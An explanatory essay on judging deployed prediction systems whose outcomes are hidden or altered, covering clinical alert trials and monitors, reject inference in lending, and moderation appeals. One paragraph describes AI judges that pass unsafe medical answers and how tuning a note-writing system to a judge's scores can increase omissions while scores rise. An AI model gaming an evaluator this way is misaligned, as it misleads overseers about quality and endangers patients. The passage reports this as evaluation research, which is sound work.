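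Running a model silently before launch avoids the dilemma, since nobody loses an alert that staff were already using. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that requires this step before clinicians see a model's output. Silent testing doesn't alter outcomes, but it cannot show what will happen when staff respond to the model. *Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict 30-Day Re-Admissions* acknowledges this limit in its plan for a heart failure study that kept predictions from doctors.

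To show that a model is safe to use, van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns the model to some caregivers or hospitals and not others. Comparing results before and after launch is cheaper, but something else may have changed at the same time. But *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that a trial usually takes at least a year, by which time the model may be out of date.

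Causal adjustment uses records the hospital already has. Suppose doctors treated three out of every four flagged patients with a certain age, blood pressure and set of test results. An analyst can count each untreated patient four times, to represent all four, and estimate how many of the group would have deteriorated without treatment. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) uses this kind of weighting to estimate the risk patients would face without statins, which lower cholesterol.

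As with loan applicants, this weighting fails if doctors treat every patient of a certain kind. It also misleads if doctors base their choice on something nobody recorded. For example, if they did not treat flagged patients who looked well, the untreated group will do better than the treated patients would have done without treatment, and the alerts will seem less useful than they are. Analysts can sometimes choose a measure that needs weaker assumptions. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses such measures, including checks of performance among patients with particular characteristics, but says they may be harder to interpret.

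### Trials that randomised alerts

Few hospitals have run such trials. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, found randomised evaluations in 16 of the records it analysed, or 5.8%. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies in emergency care, and only three measured the effects of using the alerts, not just their diagnostic accuracy.

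*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two randomised trials of sepsis alerts that had encouraging results. In the MetroHealth trial of the Epic alert, staff could see the alerts for 285 emergency patients with sepsis, while another 313 received standard care. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours in the standard-care group. Over 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days for those in standard care.

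In a cluster-randomised trial at a Thai hospital, 68.4% of the 256 sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of the 318 in the other group. The median wait was only four minutes shorter (46 minutes rather than 50), so the alert seems to have helped mainly patients who would otherwise have waited longest. However, an alert can affect who is diagnosed with sepsis. If it prompted doctors to identify milder cases, the alert group would look healthier for that reason alone. Researchers can avoid this bias by comparing all patients in each group, whatever their diagnosis.

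Faster treatment does not necessarily reduce deaths, and in the same review only the two non-randomised studies reported effects on mortality. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) uses a simulation to show why accuracy is no substitute for measuring patient outcomes. The simulation represents patients as points drifting along a line towards a bad outcome, and treatment pushes them back. A correct alert cannot help if it comes when the point is already moving too fast for treatment to stop it.

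A study of cardiac arrest alerts shows what can go wrong without randomisation. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 ward patients who triggered an alert. Clinicians reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours, and 1.06% of this group had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest. After statistical adjustment, the reassessed or treated patients had a 46% lower risk.

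This comparison may overstate the alert's benefit. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, would seem to count in the "usual care" group. Clinicians may also not have acted on alerts for patients they had already decided not to treat aggressively. The percentages correspond to about 15 cardiac arrests versus 31, so a few such patients could account for much of the difference.

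A stronger test of cardiac arrest alerts is planned in South Korea. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes the plan for a staggered rollout in several hospitals. Some of the team work for VUNO, a medical AI company in Seoul.

### Monitoring without outcomes

While a hospital waits for a trial, or if it can't afford one, it can still watch for signs of trouble that don't depend on outcomes. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe how Stanford Health Care does this. It monitors three things:

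- system integrity, such as whether the software is running and whether changes to other hospital systems have broken it;
- performance, or whether the system stays accurate as medical practice and the incoming data change;
- impact, or whether it still benefits clinicians and patients.

Measuring benefit to patients requires finding out what happened to them, whereas checking integrity or drift in the incoming data does not. Stanford's monitoring plans also name the person who must act when a measure changes and say what that person should do, which addresses the last of the five steps from a result to a correction. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost are a problem for health systems with fewer resources. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) writes that most health systems lack the staff or money to monitor models comprehensively.

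Some teams track the data going into a model or the predictions coming out. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists several methods, including one that uses a shift in the pattern of predictions to detect a change in how a hospital takes its scans. Dolin and colleagues argue that whether the data have changed and whether accuracy has fallen are separate questions that need separate statistical tests, ideally ones that work with few labels.

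Altered outcomes do not distort this kind of monitoring. In the first example, the model flags 200 patients in 1,000 whether or not treatment works, so a chart of its alerts would stay flat. But the chart at the cancer centre would also stay flat, so it would not show the 20 additional deaths.

Logs can at least preserve evidence for a later study. PACS-AI records each input, output, time and model version, along with the clinician's response, and includes a question about what the clinician did next. These entries are mostly process feedback, but they are also the treatment records required for causal adjustment.

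### What disagreement between models can detect

Diagnostic tools avoid part of the problem, because treatment cannot change whether a patient's brain was bleeding at the time of the scan. It is still hard to get someone to check the tool's answer. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a monitor at Stanford for a commercial tool that looks for such bleeding. They trained five other models for the same task and counted how many agreed with the tool on each scan. This method works even when the manufacturer keeps the tool's workings secret.

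They tested the monitor on 2,919 scans for which they knew the correct answer:

| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The tool was wrong in 35% of the scans where at least one model disagreed, compared with 9% of those where all five agreed. Radiologists could use disagreement to decide which scans to examine more closely, and a gradual rise in disagreement might be a sign that the patients or scanners had changed.

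The joint failures, which Fang and colleagues describe as a small share of cases, make up less than 5% of all scans but 23% of the tool's errors. The published totals imply that 117 of the 138 were bleeds that the tool and all five models missed. These were mostly very faint bleeds, or scans with other features that were easy to confuse with bleeding. A radiologist who saw unanimous agreement might be less likely to look for them.

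Some of the other 454 errors would also have gone without a second look. When the tool found no bleeding, the researchers' settings called for extra caution only if all five models disagreed. More sensitive settings would catch more errors but create more work, especially where bleeds are rare. If 5% of patients had a bleed and radiologists were always right the second time, rechecking the doubtful negative results would improve accuracy by 0.41% and require unnecessary reviews in 1.4% of cases.

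Disagreement between models helps reveal errors only if the models make different mistakes. The five monitoring models all learned from the same collection of up to 18,370 labelled scans, so a consistent error in those labels could pass to all five. Although the monitor works without new labels, it still needs many existing ones for training. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) also report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that the monitor's performance varied by gender, age and race, probably because some groups were under-represented in the training data.

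Shared mistakes are also a problem when one language model grades another's work. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI "judges" that score medical notes and advice. In one evaluation of a system for pediatricians, judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe, and agreed with one another more than with the physicians. In another study, eight kinds of judge did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. If a team keeps the version of a note-writing system that the judge scores highest, such omissions may become more common while the scores improve.

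Hospitals can also take labels from radiologists' reports, as the Assess-AI registry does. Nirujan and colleagues caution that the process for producing such labels may be unreliable. The risk is greater if the radiologist saw the AI's answer before writing the report. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

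They propose that people review a random sample of the cases where everyone agreed, without seeing the AI's answer. This takes relatively few labels. In a random sample of 100 scans where all five models agreed with the Stanford tool, a careful reviewer would find eight or nine errors.

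## Loan applicants whose repayment is never seen

Lenders get fuller feedback on the loans they make than most hospitals get on their alerts. A lender receives payments under a number that also identifies the application, so it can link almost every repayment or default to the score that preceded it. It can then check whether borrowers with a predicted default risk of 5% defaulted about 5% of the time, and revise the scores if they did not. But it can do this only for people who got a loan, and some lenders refuse most applicants.

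### What lenders learn from approved loans

Feedback on a loan takes months or years to arrive. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Monedo classed borrowers as bad after at least three consecutive months of delinquency, so identifying a bad loan took at least three months. Good loans take longer to confirm, because someone with a three-year loan can stop paying in the last year. A lender that can't wait can use the first missed payment as a provisional label, but some borrowers who miss a payment will catch up, and others who have paid on time so far will default later.

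American bank supervisors encourage banks to compare their models' predictions with results. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the current guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026. The agencies call this comparison "outcomes analysis" and advise banks to consider recalibrating or rebuilding a model whose errors are large or persistent. They recommend the same checks for models bought from outside suppliers, and let each bank decide how often to check.

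The guidance replaced a version from 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional scoring models and other non-generative AI, but not generative or agentic AI.

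It does not mention refused applicants, so a bank could follow the guidance carefully for years without checking a single refusal.

Even among approved borrowers, a credit score can alter the outcome, because a low score can help cause a default. Duarte and Fonseca (2026) measured this in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* using a quirk of American credit scoring. A lender's inquiry can lower an applicant's score, but the scoring rule counts several inquiries within 14 days as one. Two people with nearly identical records can therefore get different scores because one made a second application a day or two later than the other, outside the 14-day window.

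Each additional counted inquiry lowered the score by five points on average. This had no effect on default among people with clean records. Among people with earlier negative marks, default rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years, and Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default in this group was self-fulfilling. They also show that a company has a reason to limit these defaults if it wants accurate forecasts, but not if it only wants to separate defaulters from everyone else. AUROC measures that separation, so defaults caused by a score can raise its AUROC.

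### How much is missing

LendingClub, an American online lender, published records of its loans and its refusals. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications from 2012, of which LendingClub refused 337,277 (86%). Of the 53,367 people who got loans, 8,644 (16%) defaulted.

Depending on how the refused applicants would have repaid, the default rate among all applicants could have been anything from 2% to 89%.

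For more than half of the applications, an analyst could not narrow this range by looking at similar applicants who were accepted, because there were none. LendingClub made no loans to the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660, or to another 23,097 with no usable score on record.

For the other applicants, the two sets of records don't quite match. The file of refusals contains the amount each person asked for, while the file of loans contains the amount after any reduction by LendingClub's credit department. Refused applicants described the loan's purpose in their own words, but borrowers' purposes are recorded as standard categories. These differences in record-keeping could affect a model's predictions as if they were differences between people.

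### How reject inference works

Reject inference covers methods that estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose 100 applicants have almost the same recorded income, debts and credit score. The lender accepts 60, and three of those (5%) default. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025) describes several ways the lender could estimate the risk of the other 40, along with many variants.

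With reweighting, the lender counts each accepted borrower 1.67 times, so that the 60 borrowers represent all 100 applicants. The lender then estimates five defaults, assuming that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as accepted ones with similar records.

With parcelling, the lender expects refused applicants to be riskier, so it multiplies the 5% default rate by a factor it chooses. If the factor is 1.5, the rate becomes 7.5%, and the lender randomly labels three of the 40 refused applicants as defaulters. The estimate is now six defaults among the 100 applicants, assuming the lender chose the right factor.

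With self-labelling, the lender trains a model on accepted borrowers and uses it to score the refused applicants. The lender then adds the model's most confident predictions to the training data as if they were real outcomes, and trains the model again. It may repeat this several times. Here the model would probably label some of the 40 as good and none as bad. The method assumes that a confident prediction about a refused applicant is usually correct, although the training data includes no real repayment outcomes for refused applicants.

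Suppose a loan officer had phoned all 100 applicants, learned that 40 had just lost their jobs, and refused those 40. The form had no field for recent job loss. If those 40 had received loans, 20 of them would have defaulted, bringing the total to 23 defaults.

| Method | Estimated defaults among the 100 |
|---|---|
| Reweighting | 5 |
| Parcelling with a factor of 1.5 | 6 |
| Self-labelling | about 3 |
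| True number | 23 |

Parcelling would have given the right answer with a factor of 10, but the lender can't tell from its records that 10 is the right factor. Banasik and Crook (2005), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, explain that many researchers attribute the need for reject inference to a missing variable like this. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who refuse applicants with a court judgment for debt even though the model scored them well.

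A lender that lets software make every decision, and saves all the data the software used, mostly avoids the problem of unrecorded information. But if the software applies a strict cut-off, no one below a certain score gets a loan, as at LendingClub, and reweighting can't help.

When a lender refuses an applicant, credit bureau records may still show whether that person repaid a loan from another lender. *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, by Barakova, Glennon and Palvia, evaluates the industry practice of using refused applicants' repayment of other debts as a proxy for how they would have repaid the refused loan. These are real outcomes, but for a different loan on different terms, and they are missing for people whom every lender refused.

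### Variables that lenders ignore

Statisticians can account for unrecorded information by using a shadow variable, a recorded fact that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on the lender's decision. Suppose that 20% of the borrowers who repaid had recently moved house, compared with 60% of those who defaulted. If the lender ignored house moves, the same two percentages should hold among refused applicants. So half of the refused applicants would have defaulted if 40% of them had recently moved, even if the loan officer relied on information that was never recorded.

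This works only if the variable predicts repayment well. If the percentages were 20% and 21%, a small error in measuring them would change the estimate a lot.

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined records from a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants. Of those accepted, 169 defaulted. A 2013 analysis that Bücker co-wrote had used the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable. The bank had ignored this number when choosing borrowers, but it barely helped predict who would default. It scored 0.33 on a test where statisticians usually want at least 10. Bücker calculates that the corrected analysis contained about as much information as 154 applications.

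None of the bank's other 12 characteristics would have worked either. Only the credit bureau score predicted default strongly enough, but the bank relied on it heavily in its decisions. Bücker found the same problem in LendingClub's 1,839,397 applications from 2014, where all six characteristics tested had influenced the company's decisions.

A lender trying to avoid defaults will use any characteristic that predicts them well, and that use disqualifies the characteristic as a shadow variable. Bücker's argument applies less to facts the lender could not see or was not allowed to use when it made the decision.

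### Monedo's random loans

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether reject inference works, partly because they could rarely check their answers. *Reject Inference* (2025) describes one camp that attributes any benefit to chance and another that considers the methods good practice with moderate gains. Most studies have tested their corrections on accepted borrowers rather than on the rejected applicants the corrections are meant for.

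Monedo had a better test. It granted a holdout group of 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, many of whom it would normally have refused, and recorded the outcomes.

| | Applications | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted after scoring | 39,579 | 39% |
| Refused after scoring | 18,047 | unknown |
| Accepted without scoring | 1,967 | 66% |

A random sample of this size estimates the default rate among all applicants to within about two percentage points. The estimate from the 39,579 ordinary loans was off by 27 points, even though there were about 20 times as many of them.

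The figures also allow a rough estimate of how many refused applicants would have repaid. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, though the study's data evidently leave out many refusals. If it would have accepted the same share of the holdout group, and 39% of those loans had gone bad, then 73% to 84% of the people it would have refused must have fallen seriously behind. The scoring system was therefore right about most of them, but 16% to 27% would have repaid. Without the random loans, Monedo would have had little basis for this estimate.

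Kozodoi and colleagues used the holdout group to measure the error in ordinary testing. They trained models on accepted borrowers, tested them on other accepted borrowers, and compared the results with the models' performance on the random loans. The AUROC from ordinary testing was typically wrong by 0.12, a large error when the true value was about 0.80. In a simulation with invented applicants, a lender that tested its model this way expected 1.4% of new borrowers to default, but 21% did.

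They then tried to correct the tests without using the random loans. Their method uses refused applicants' existing scores to simulate whether they would have defaulted. An applicant whose score implies a 70% risk of default is labeled a defaulter in about 70% of the runs. The method calculates the model's accuracy in each run, using real outcomes for accepted borrowers and simulated ones for refused applicants, and averages the results. This reduced the typical error in the AUROC from 0.12 to 0.01.

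Made-up labels help, even though they come from a score that nobody has checked on refused applicants, because leaving these applicants out, as ordinary testing does, is usually a worse mistake than guessing their risk roughly. In the simulations, the method still beat ordinary testing when the scores were poor and when staff had overridden the model using unrecorded information, although its estimates became less accurate.

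Improving the model itself was harder. The table compares how models trained in different ways performed on the random loans. The last column shows the share of bad loans if the lender accepted the safest-looking 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUROC | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
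| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Selective self-labelling | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The study's own method, selective self-labelling, discards refused applicants who are very different from accepted borrowers, because the model has little information about people like them, and those who are very similar, because they add little. A simple model then labels the remaining applicants whose outcomes it predicts with most confidence, and a more complex model is trained on the enlarged data. In the simulations, the best versions labelled only about 3% to 9% of refused applicants. Labelling more made the training data more representative but the predictions worse.

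The best method prevented about 18 bad loans in every 1,000, and the older methods barely improved on ignoring refused applicants. Three of the five researchers worked at Monedo at the time, and the data come from one lender with very risky customers and automated decisions. Unrecorded information probably mattered less there than at a bank where staff interview applicants. In the simulations, a statistical model designed to account for unrecorded information did better than self-labelling when staff overrode more than about 20% of decisions.

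Kozodoi and colleagues also estimated profits, assuming an average loan of $375, interest of about 17% and a loss of half the amount owed when a borrower defaults. Better training was worth $2.97 a loan. Better testing was worth $29.27, because it helped the lender choose how many applicants to accept. The $29.27 is hard to reconcile with their statement that better testing raised the return per dollar lent by at most 5.67 percentage points, which would be about $21 on a $375 loan. By either figure, the lender gained several times more from testing its model better than from training it better.

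The paper does not report the cost of the random loans, but its assumptions imply a rough figure. With 66% of the loans going bad, the lender would lose an average of about $80 per loan, or $158,000 on all 1,967. The added cost of lending at random would be somewhat lower, because Monedo would have made some of these loans anyway. About 1,300 of the borrowers fell at least three months behind on their payments.

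### What newer methods add

Recent work has made reject inference more cautious. Ribeiro and Raimundo use outlier detection to find the refused applicants who most resemble accepted borrowers, and label only those whose outcomes a second model predicts with high confidence. In their tests on two large datasets, reject inference generally involved a trade-off between AUROC and measures designed to take refused applicants into account. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, a shorter account of the same method, reports a similar trade-off.

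That trade-off is hard to interpret without a sample like Monedo's. A method that loses a little accuracy among accepted borrowers but scores better on a measure that includes refused applicants may be an improvement for the people who apply, or it may have labelled the refused applicants wrongly. Ribeiro and Raimundo reasonably argue that accuracy among accepted borrowers is the wrong goal, but checking a better goal still requires outcomes.

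Repeated retraining can also mislead. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, found that accuracy fell slightly as models learned only from applicants whom earlier models had accepted. Bücker cites their later work on reject inference, in which a model's accuracy could rise over several rounds of retraining while its sensitivity collapsed. A model that labels most refused applicants as good and then trains on those labels will find fewer and fewer defaulters.

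The most useful evidence comes from lenders that act on the corrected scores, because they can then see whether some applicants they would have refused repay their loans. *Combating Sampling Bias* reports experiments and early results from a deployed model that used self-labelling. The model could increase approvals by up to 8.8% with a similar default rate. Some of the additional borrowers were presumably people the old model would have refused, so their loans supplied some of the missing repayment records.

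### Comparing strict and lenient officers

Where people make the decisions, a lender can learn about some refusals without making any new loans, because some loan officers accept applicants whom others would refuse. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues developed a method called contraction that takes advantage of this. In a hypothetical bank, it would work like this:

1. The bank randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two loan officers.
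2. The strict officer approves 700 people, and 49 default. That is 4.9% of all applicants.
3. The lenient officer approves 900 people, so the bank knows how all 900 repaid.
4. The bank's model ranks these 900 by risk and removes the 200 it considers riskiest, leaving 700.
5. The bank looks up the results and finds that 35 of the 700 defaulted. That is 3.5% of all applicants.

The model has 14 fewer defaults than the strict officer at the same approval rate. The approval rates have to match because anyone can reduce defaults by lending to fewer people. The model chooses only among people who got loans, so the bank knows whether each of them repaid.

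The main assumption is that applicants are assigned to officers at random. If the bank sends difficult cases to its strictest officer, that officer's 1,000 applicants will be riskier, and the model will look better than it is. With 1,000 applicants per officer, the difference of 1.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so it could be due to chance. The bank would need around 3,000 applications per officer to detect a difference of this size reliably.

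A subtler problem is that the test compares the strict officer with the lenient officer and the model together, not with the model alone. The lenient officer has already refused 100 people, perhaps because of something they said in an interview. The model alone might have accepted some of them, and more than 35 borrowers might have defaulted.

Contraction also can't test a model that would approve more than 900 people, and it is little help with applicants whom every officer refuses. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that when experts consistently agree about a kind of case, developers can use their shared judgment as a label. This is sensible if the agreement comes from expertise, but if all the officers share a prejudice, the model will learn it.

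The best-known study of this kind, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, compared judges' bail decisions with those of an algorithm that predicted which defendants would get into trouble before trial. Their simulation suggested that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 25% in certain situations, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Project Could Help Judges to Cut Crime* (2017). They found that it could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while lowering the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. Judges seemed to do worse because they treated irrelevant details as informative.

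These are estimates of what would have happened if courts had followed the algorithm. They don't show how judges would respond to its advice, which they could ignore. D'Amour describes newer methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) that clarify and improve on the rules of thumb analysts had been using to evaluate AI systems in such settings.

### Who bears the cost of missing results

Missing feedback most harms people lenders already know little about. Someone with a thin credit file has had few loans or cards, so the credit bureau has little to report. This person may be as likely to repay as anyone else, but the lender can't tell.

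Suppose a lender makes money as long as fewer than 8% of its borrowers default, and it has two groups of 100 applicants, each with 10 future defaulters. In the first group, the lender uses long credit histories to identify 60 people with a default rate of 3%, and it lends to them. In the second group, everyone has so little credit history that the lender can't tell them apart and estimates a 10% risk for each. It refuses all 100, including 90 who would have repaid, and none of them gains the credit history that would help next time.

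Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) found that widely used American credit scores were less reliable for groups that lenders had historically underserved, mainly because their credit files contained less useful information and much less because of how the scoring models were designed. The paper estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the gap in mortgage approval rates. A lender can't achieve this by adjusting its formula, because the formula already uses whatever the files contain. Someone has to collect more information, and lending to people is one way to get it.

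Missing results also make discrimination hard to measure. To find out whether a bank wrongly refuses one group more often than another, an investigator needs to know how many people in each group would have repaid, including those who never got a loan. Comparing default rates among accepted borrowers can be misleading. Suppose two groups would repay equally well overall, but loan officers demand a better impression at interview from group B than from group A. Accepted borrowers in group B might then default 4% of the time, compared with 8% for accepted borrowers in group A.

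A model trained on these borrowers may then favour group B. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2020) calls this "bias reversal" and gives the example of police searches, where police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying something illegal only if they search that person. The effect depends on loan officers having used information that the model lacks, and it does not help members of group B whom the officers had already turned away.

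Differences between lenient and strict officers can help here too. If officers who approved 70%, 80% and 90% of group B saw default rates of 4%, 5% and 6% among their borrowers, and the trend continued, an officer who approved everyone would see 7%. An investigator can repeat this for group A and then work out how many reliable applicants in each group the bank refused.

Economists have applied this reasoning to bail judges in New York City. The algorithms they built removed the measured discrimination and predicted misconduct more accurately. But the method depends on applicants being randomly assigned to officers and on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient officer. If the last 10% of applicants are much riskier than the rest, the estimate of 7% will be too low.

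### Lending in order to learn

The most direct way to fill the gap is to lend to some people the model would refuse, which is called exploration. Ribeiro and Raimundo note that approving everybody would be too expensive for most lenders, but a lender can approve a small random share and record the probability it used. If it approves one in ten of the applicants the model would refuse, it counts each of their outcomes ten times when it retrains the model.

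The lender in the earlier example refused 400 of its 1,000 applicants, and 160 of those 400 would have defaulted. Suppose it earns $100 on each loan repaid in full and loses $500 on each default, so lending to a group is profitable only if fewer than about 17% default. The refused applicants would have defaulted at a rate of 40%, so refusing them as a group was a sensible business decision, even though 240 of them would have repaid and were wrongly refused.

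Exploration becomes profitable if it reveals a safer group among the 400 applicants. Suppose 100 of them are self-employed and only 10 of those would default, while 150 of the other 300 would. If the lender accepts one in ten of each group, it makes 40 loans, 16 of which default, and loses $5,600. Ten loans to self-employed people are too few to show reliably that they are safer borrowers. After five such batches of applicants, the lender would have 50 of these loans to judge by and would have lost $28,000. Accepting all self-employed applicants would then earn it $4,000 a batch, so it would need seven more batches to recover the money.

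A policy that adjusts as results arrive would cost far less. After the first batch, 15 of the 30 other borrowers have defaulted, which is strong evidence that lending to this group loses money, so the lender can stop. It keeps lending to the self-employed, where one of ten defaulted, and makes about $400 a batch while it learns. After five batches its total loss is $4,000, which it can earn back with the next batch.

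Real lenders would find this harder. Results might take a year or more to arrive, and the lender would have to decide on several more batches of applicants before it knew about the first. A recession could make a reliable group look risky. With thousands of recorded characteristics, as at Monedo, applicants can be grouped in many ways, and some groups will look safe by chance in a small sample.

Lenders can reduce the cost of exploring by limiting it to applicants just below their usual cut-off, who are the safest of those they would normally reject. This would be a good way to decide whether to lower the cut-off slightly, but lenders would learn nothing about the applicants furthest below it, whose records contain the least information.

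The harm to borrowers is harder to measure in money. A lender that explores gives applicants the loans they asked for, whereas a hospital that hides an alert withholds something that might have helped the patient. But the lender makes these loans when its model predicts trouble, and a default can leave borrowers with debt collectors and a worse credit record. Duarte and Fonseca's results suggest that a lower credit score may itself make another default more likely for people who have had earlier problems.

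But if lenders never explore, they will go on refusing reliable applicants. There are probably more of these applicants at a cautious bank than at Monedo, where about two-thirds of the random loans went bad. The case for exploration is therefore strongest where lenders refuse many people who are only moderately risky, and weakest in high-cost lending to people already in difficulty. In either case, lenders could make exploratory loans small and forgive part of the debt if the borrower can't repay. Each result would then cost more, but some of the cost would shift from the borrower to the lender.

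## Removed posts and what appeals reveal about mistakes

A lender can't find out whether someone it refused would have repaid, but a social media company can still read a post it removed. It can ask a second reviewer whether the post broke the rules, and do the same for posts it left up. In principle, it can therefore measure both the posts it wrongly removed (false positives) and the rule-breaking posts it missed (false negatives).

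A second reading provides only process feedback. It can show that the company applied its rule correctly, but not that removing the post did any good. A platform could win every appeal under rules that do nothing to reduce bullying or violence. It could also lose an appeal because a post broke no rule, even though the post did real damage.

### How a platform removes a post

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU in the first half of that year, describes three kinds of automated tool. Rate limits cap how fast an account can act, which hinders bots. Matching software looks for copies of text, images and videos that Meta has already judged to break its rules. Classifiers are AI models that estimate how likely a new post is to break a particular rule.

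Suppose, with invented thresholds, that a classifier removes a post that is at least 95% likely to break the rule and demotes one that scores between 80% and 95%, so that fewer people see it. If a post scores lower but is spreading fast or might involve a serious danger, such as suicide, the software sends it to a human reviewer. Everything else stays up.

Information about mistakes can then come back in several ways:

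- the person who posted it appeals;
- someone who sees a post that stayed up reports it, and may appeal if the platform leaves it there;
- the company re-reviews old decisions, for example because a tool is behaving oddly;
- reviewers label a random sample of posts.

A random sample is the best basis for estimating how many mistakes there are because, unlike appeals and reports, it doesn't depend on somebody complaining.

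Platforms now automate most content moderation, though the share varies by rule. In Meta's report, automated tools made 81% of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary Facebook posts. They made 94% of removals for nudity, but only 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement, where context matters more. *Trading nuance for scale?* examined 439 million moderation decisions by eight large platforms and found that the vast majority were enforced automatically.

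### Why reversal rates mislead

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. Suppose also that people whose posts broke no rule are more likely to appeal, and that the reviewers who decide appeals are always right.

| | Wrongly removed | Rightly removed | All removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Share appealed | 10% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Appeals | 1,000 | 1,800 | 2,800 |
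| Posts restored | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The platform reverses 1,000 of 2,800 appealed decisions, or 36%, and the restored posts make up 1% of all removals. Its true error rate is 10%, so the first figure makes its moderation look much worse than it is, and the second makes it look much better. Appeals have uncovered only one mistake in ten, and the other 9,000 wrongly removed posts stay down.

Reversal rates are also a poor way to compare platforms. Imagine a second platform that removes 100,000 posts, 20,000 of them wrongly, and where 5% of people appeal whether or not they broke a rule. It receives 5,000 appeals and grants 1,000 of them, a reversal rate of 20%. It makes twice as many mistakes as the first platform but has a much lower reversal rate.

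Appeal rates vary with the reason for removal. Facebook users in the EU appealed about 4% of removals for spam, 14% of those for nudity and 23% of those for bullying. The design of the appeal process probably matters too. According to Slaughter and May, the European Commission has reached a preliminary finding that Meta's mechanisms for challenging moderation decisions do not comply with EU law. A confusing form could deter appeals, so that fewer mistakes come to light and the platform's published figures look better.

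If the first platform's reviewers spent the same effort on 2,800 randomly chosen removals, they could estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. But they would find and restore only about 280 wrongly removed posts, instead of the 1,000 restored through appeals. A random sample is therefore a better way to measure how often posts are removed by mistake, even though appeals help more people who have lost one.

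### YouTube in 2020

When the Covid-19 pandemic kept many human reviewers away from work, YouTube could either rely more on software and remove too much, or rely on fewer people and leave more rule-breaking videos online, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). It chose the first. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes April to June as the first full quarter of this arrangement and the quarter with the most removals in the site's history.

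| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | roughly 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The first removal figure is an estimate based on the headline of TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The exact appeal counts come from MyJoyOnline, and the reinstatement figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

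Appeals rose in step with removals, at about 3% of removals in both quarters, so the number of appeals alone would not have shown that accuracy had fallen. The share of appeals that succeeded doubled, which is much stronger evidence of a fall but doesn't show how large it was. If wrongly removed videos were five times as likely to prompt an appeal, as in the example above, the true error rate rose from about 6% to 17%. If all removed videos were equally likely to prompt one, it rose from 25% to 50%. Depending on the assumption, YouTube could have wrongly removed about 1.9 million or 5.7 million videos in the second quarter, and it reinstated 161,000.

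Some of these mistakes resulted from a deliberate policy. YouTube applied stricter automatic rules to subjects it considered especially sensitive, and removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Appeals gave it some idea of how this hurt the people who made the videos, but it had no comparable figure for the benefit, such as how many viewers the extra removals had protected.

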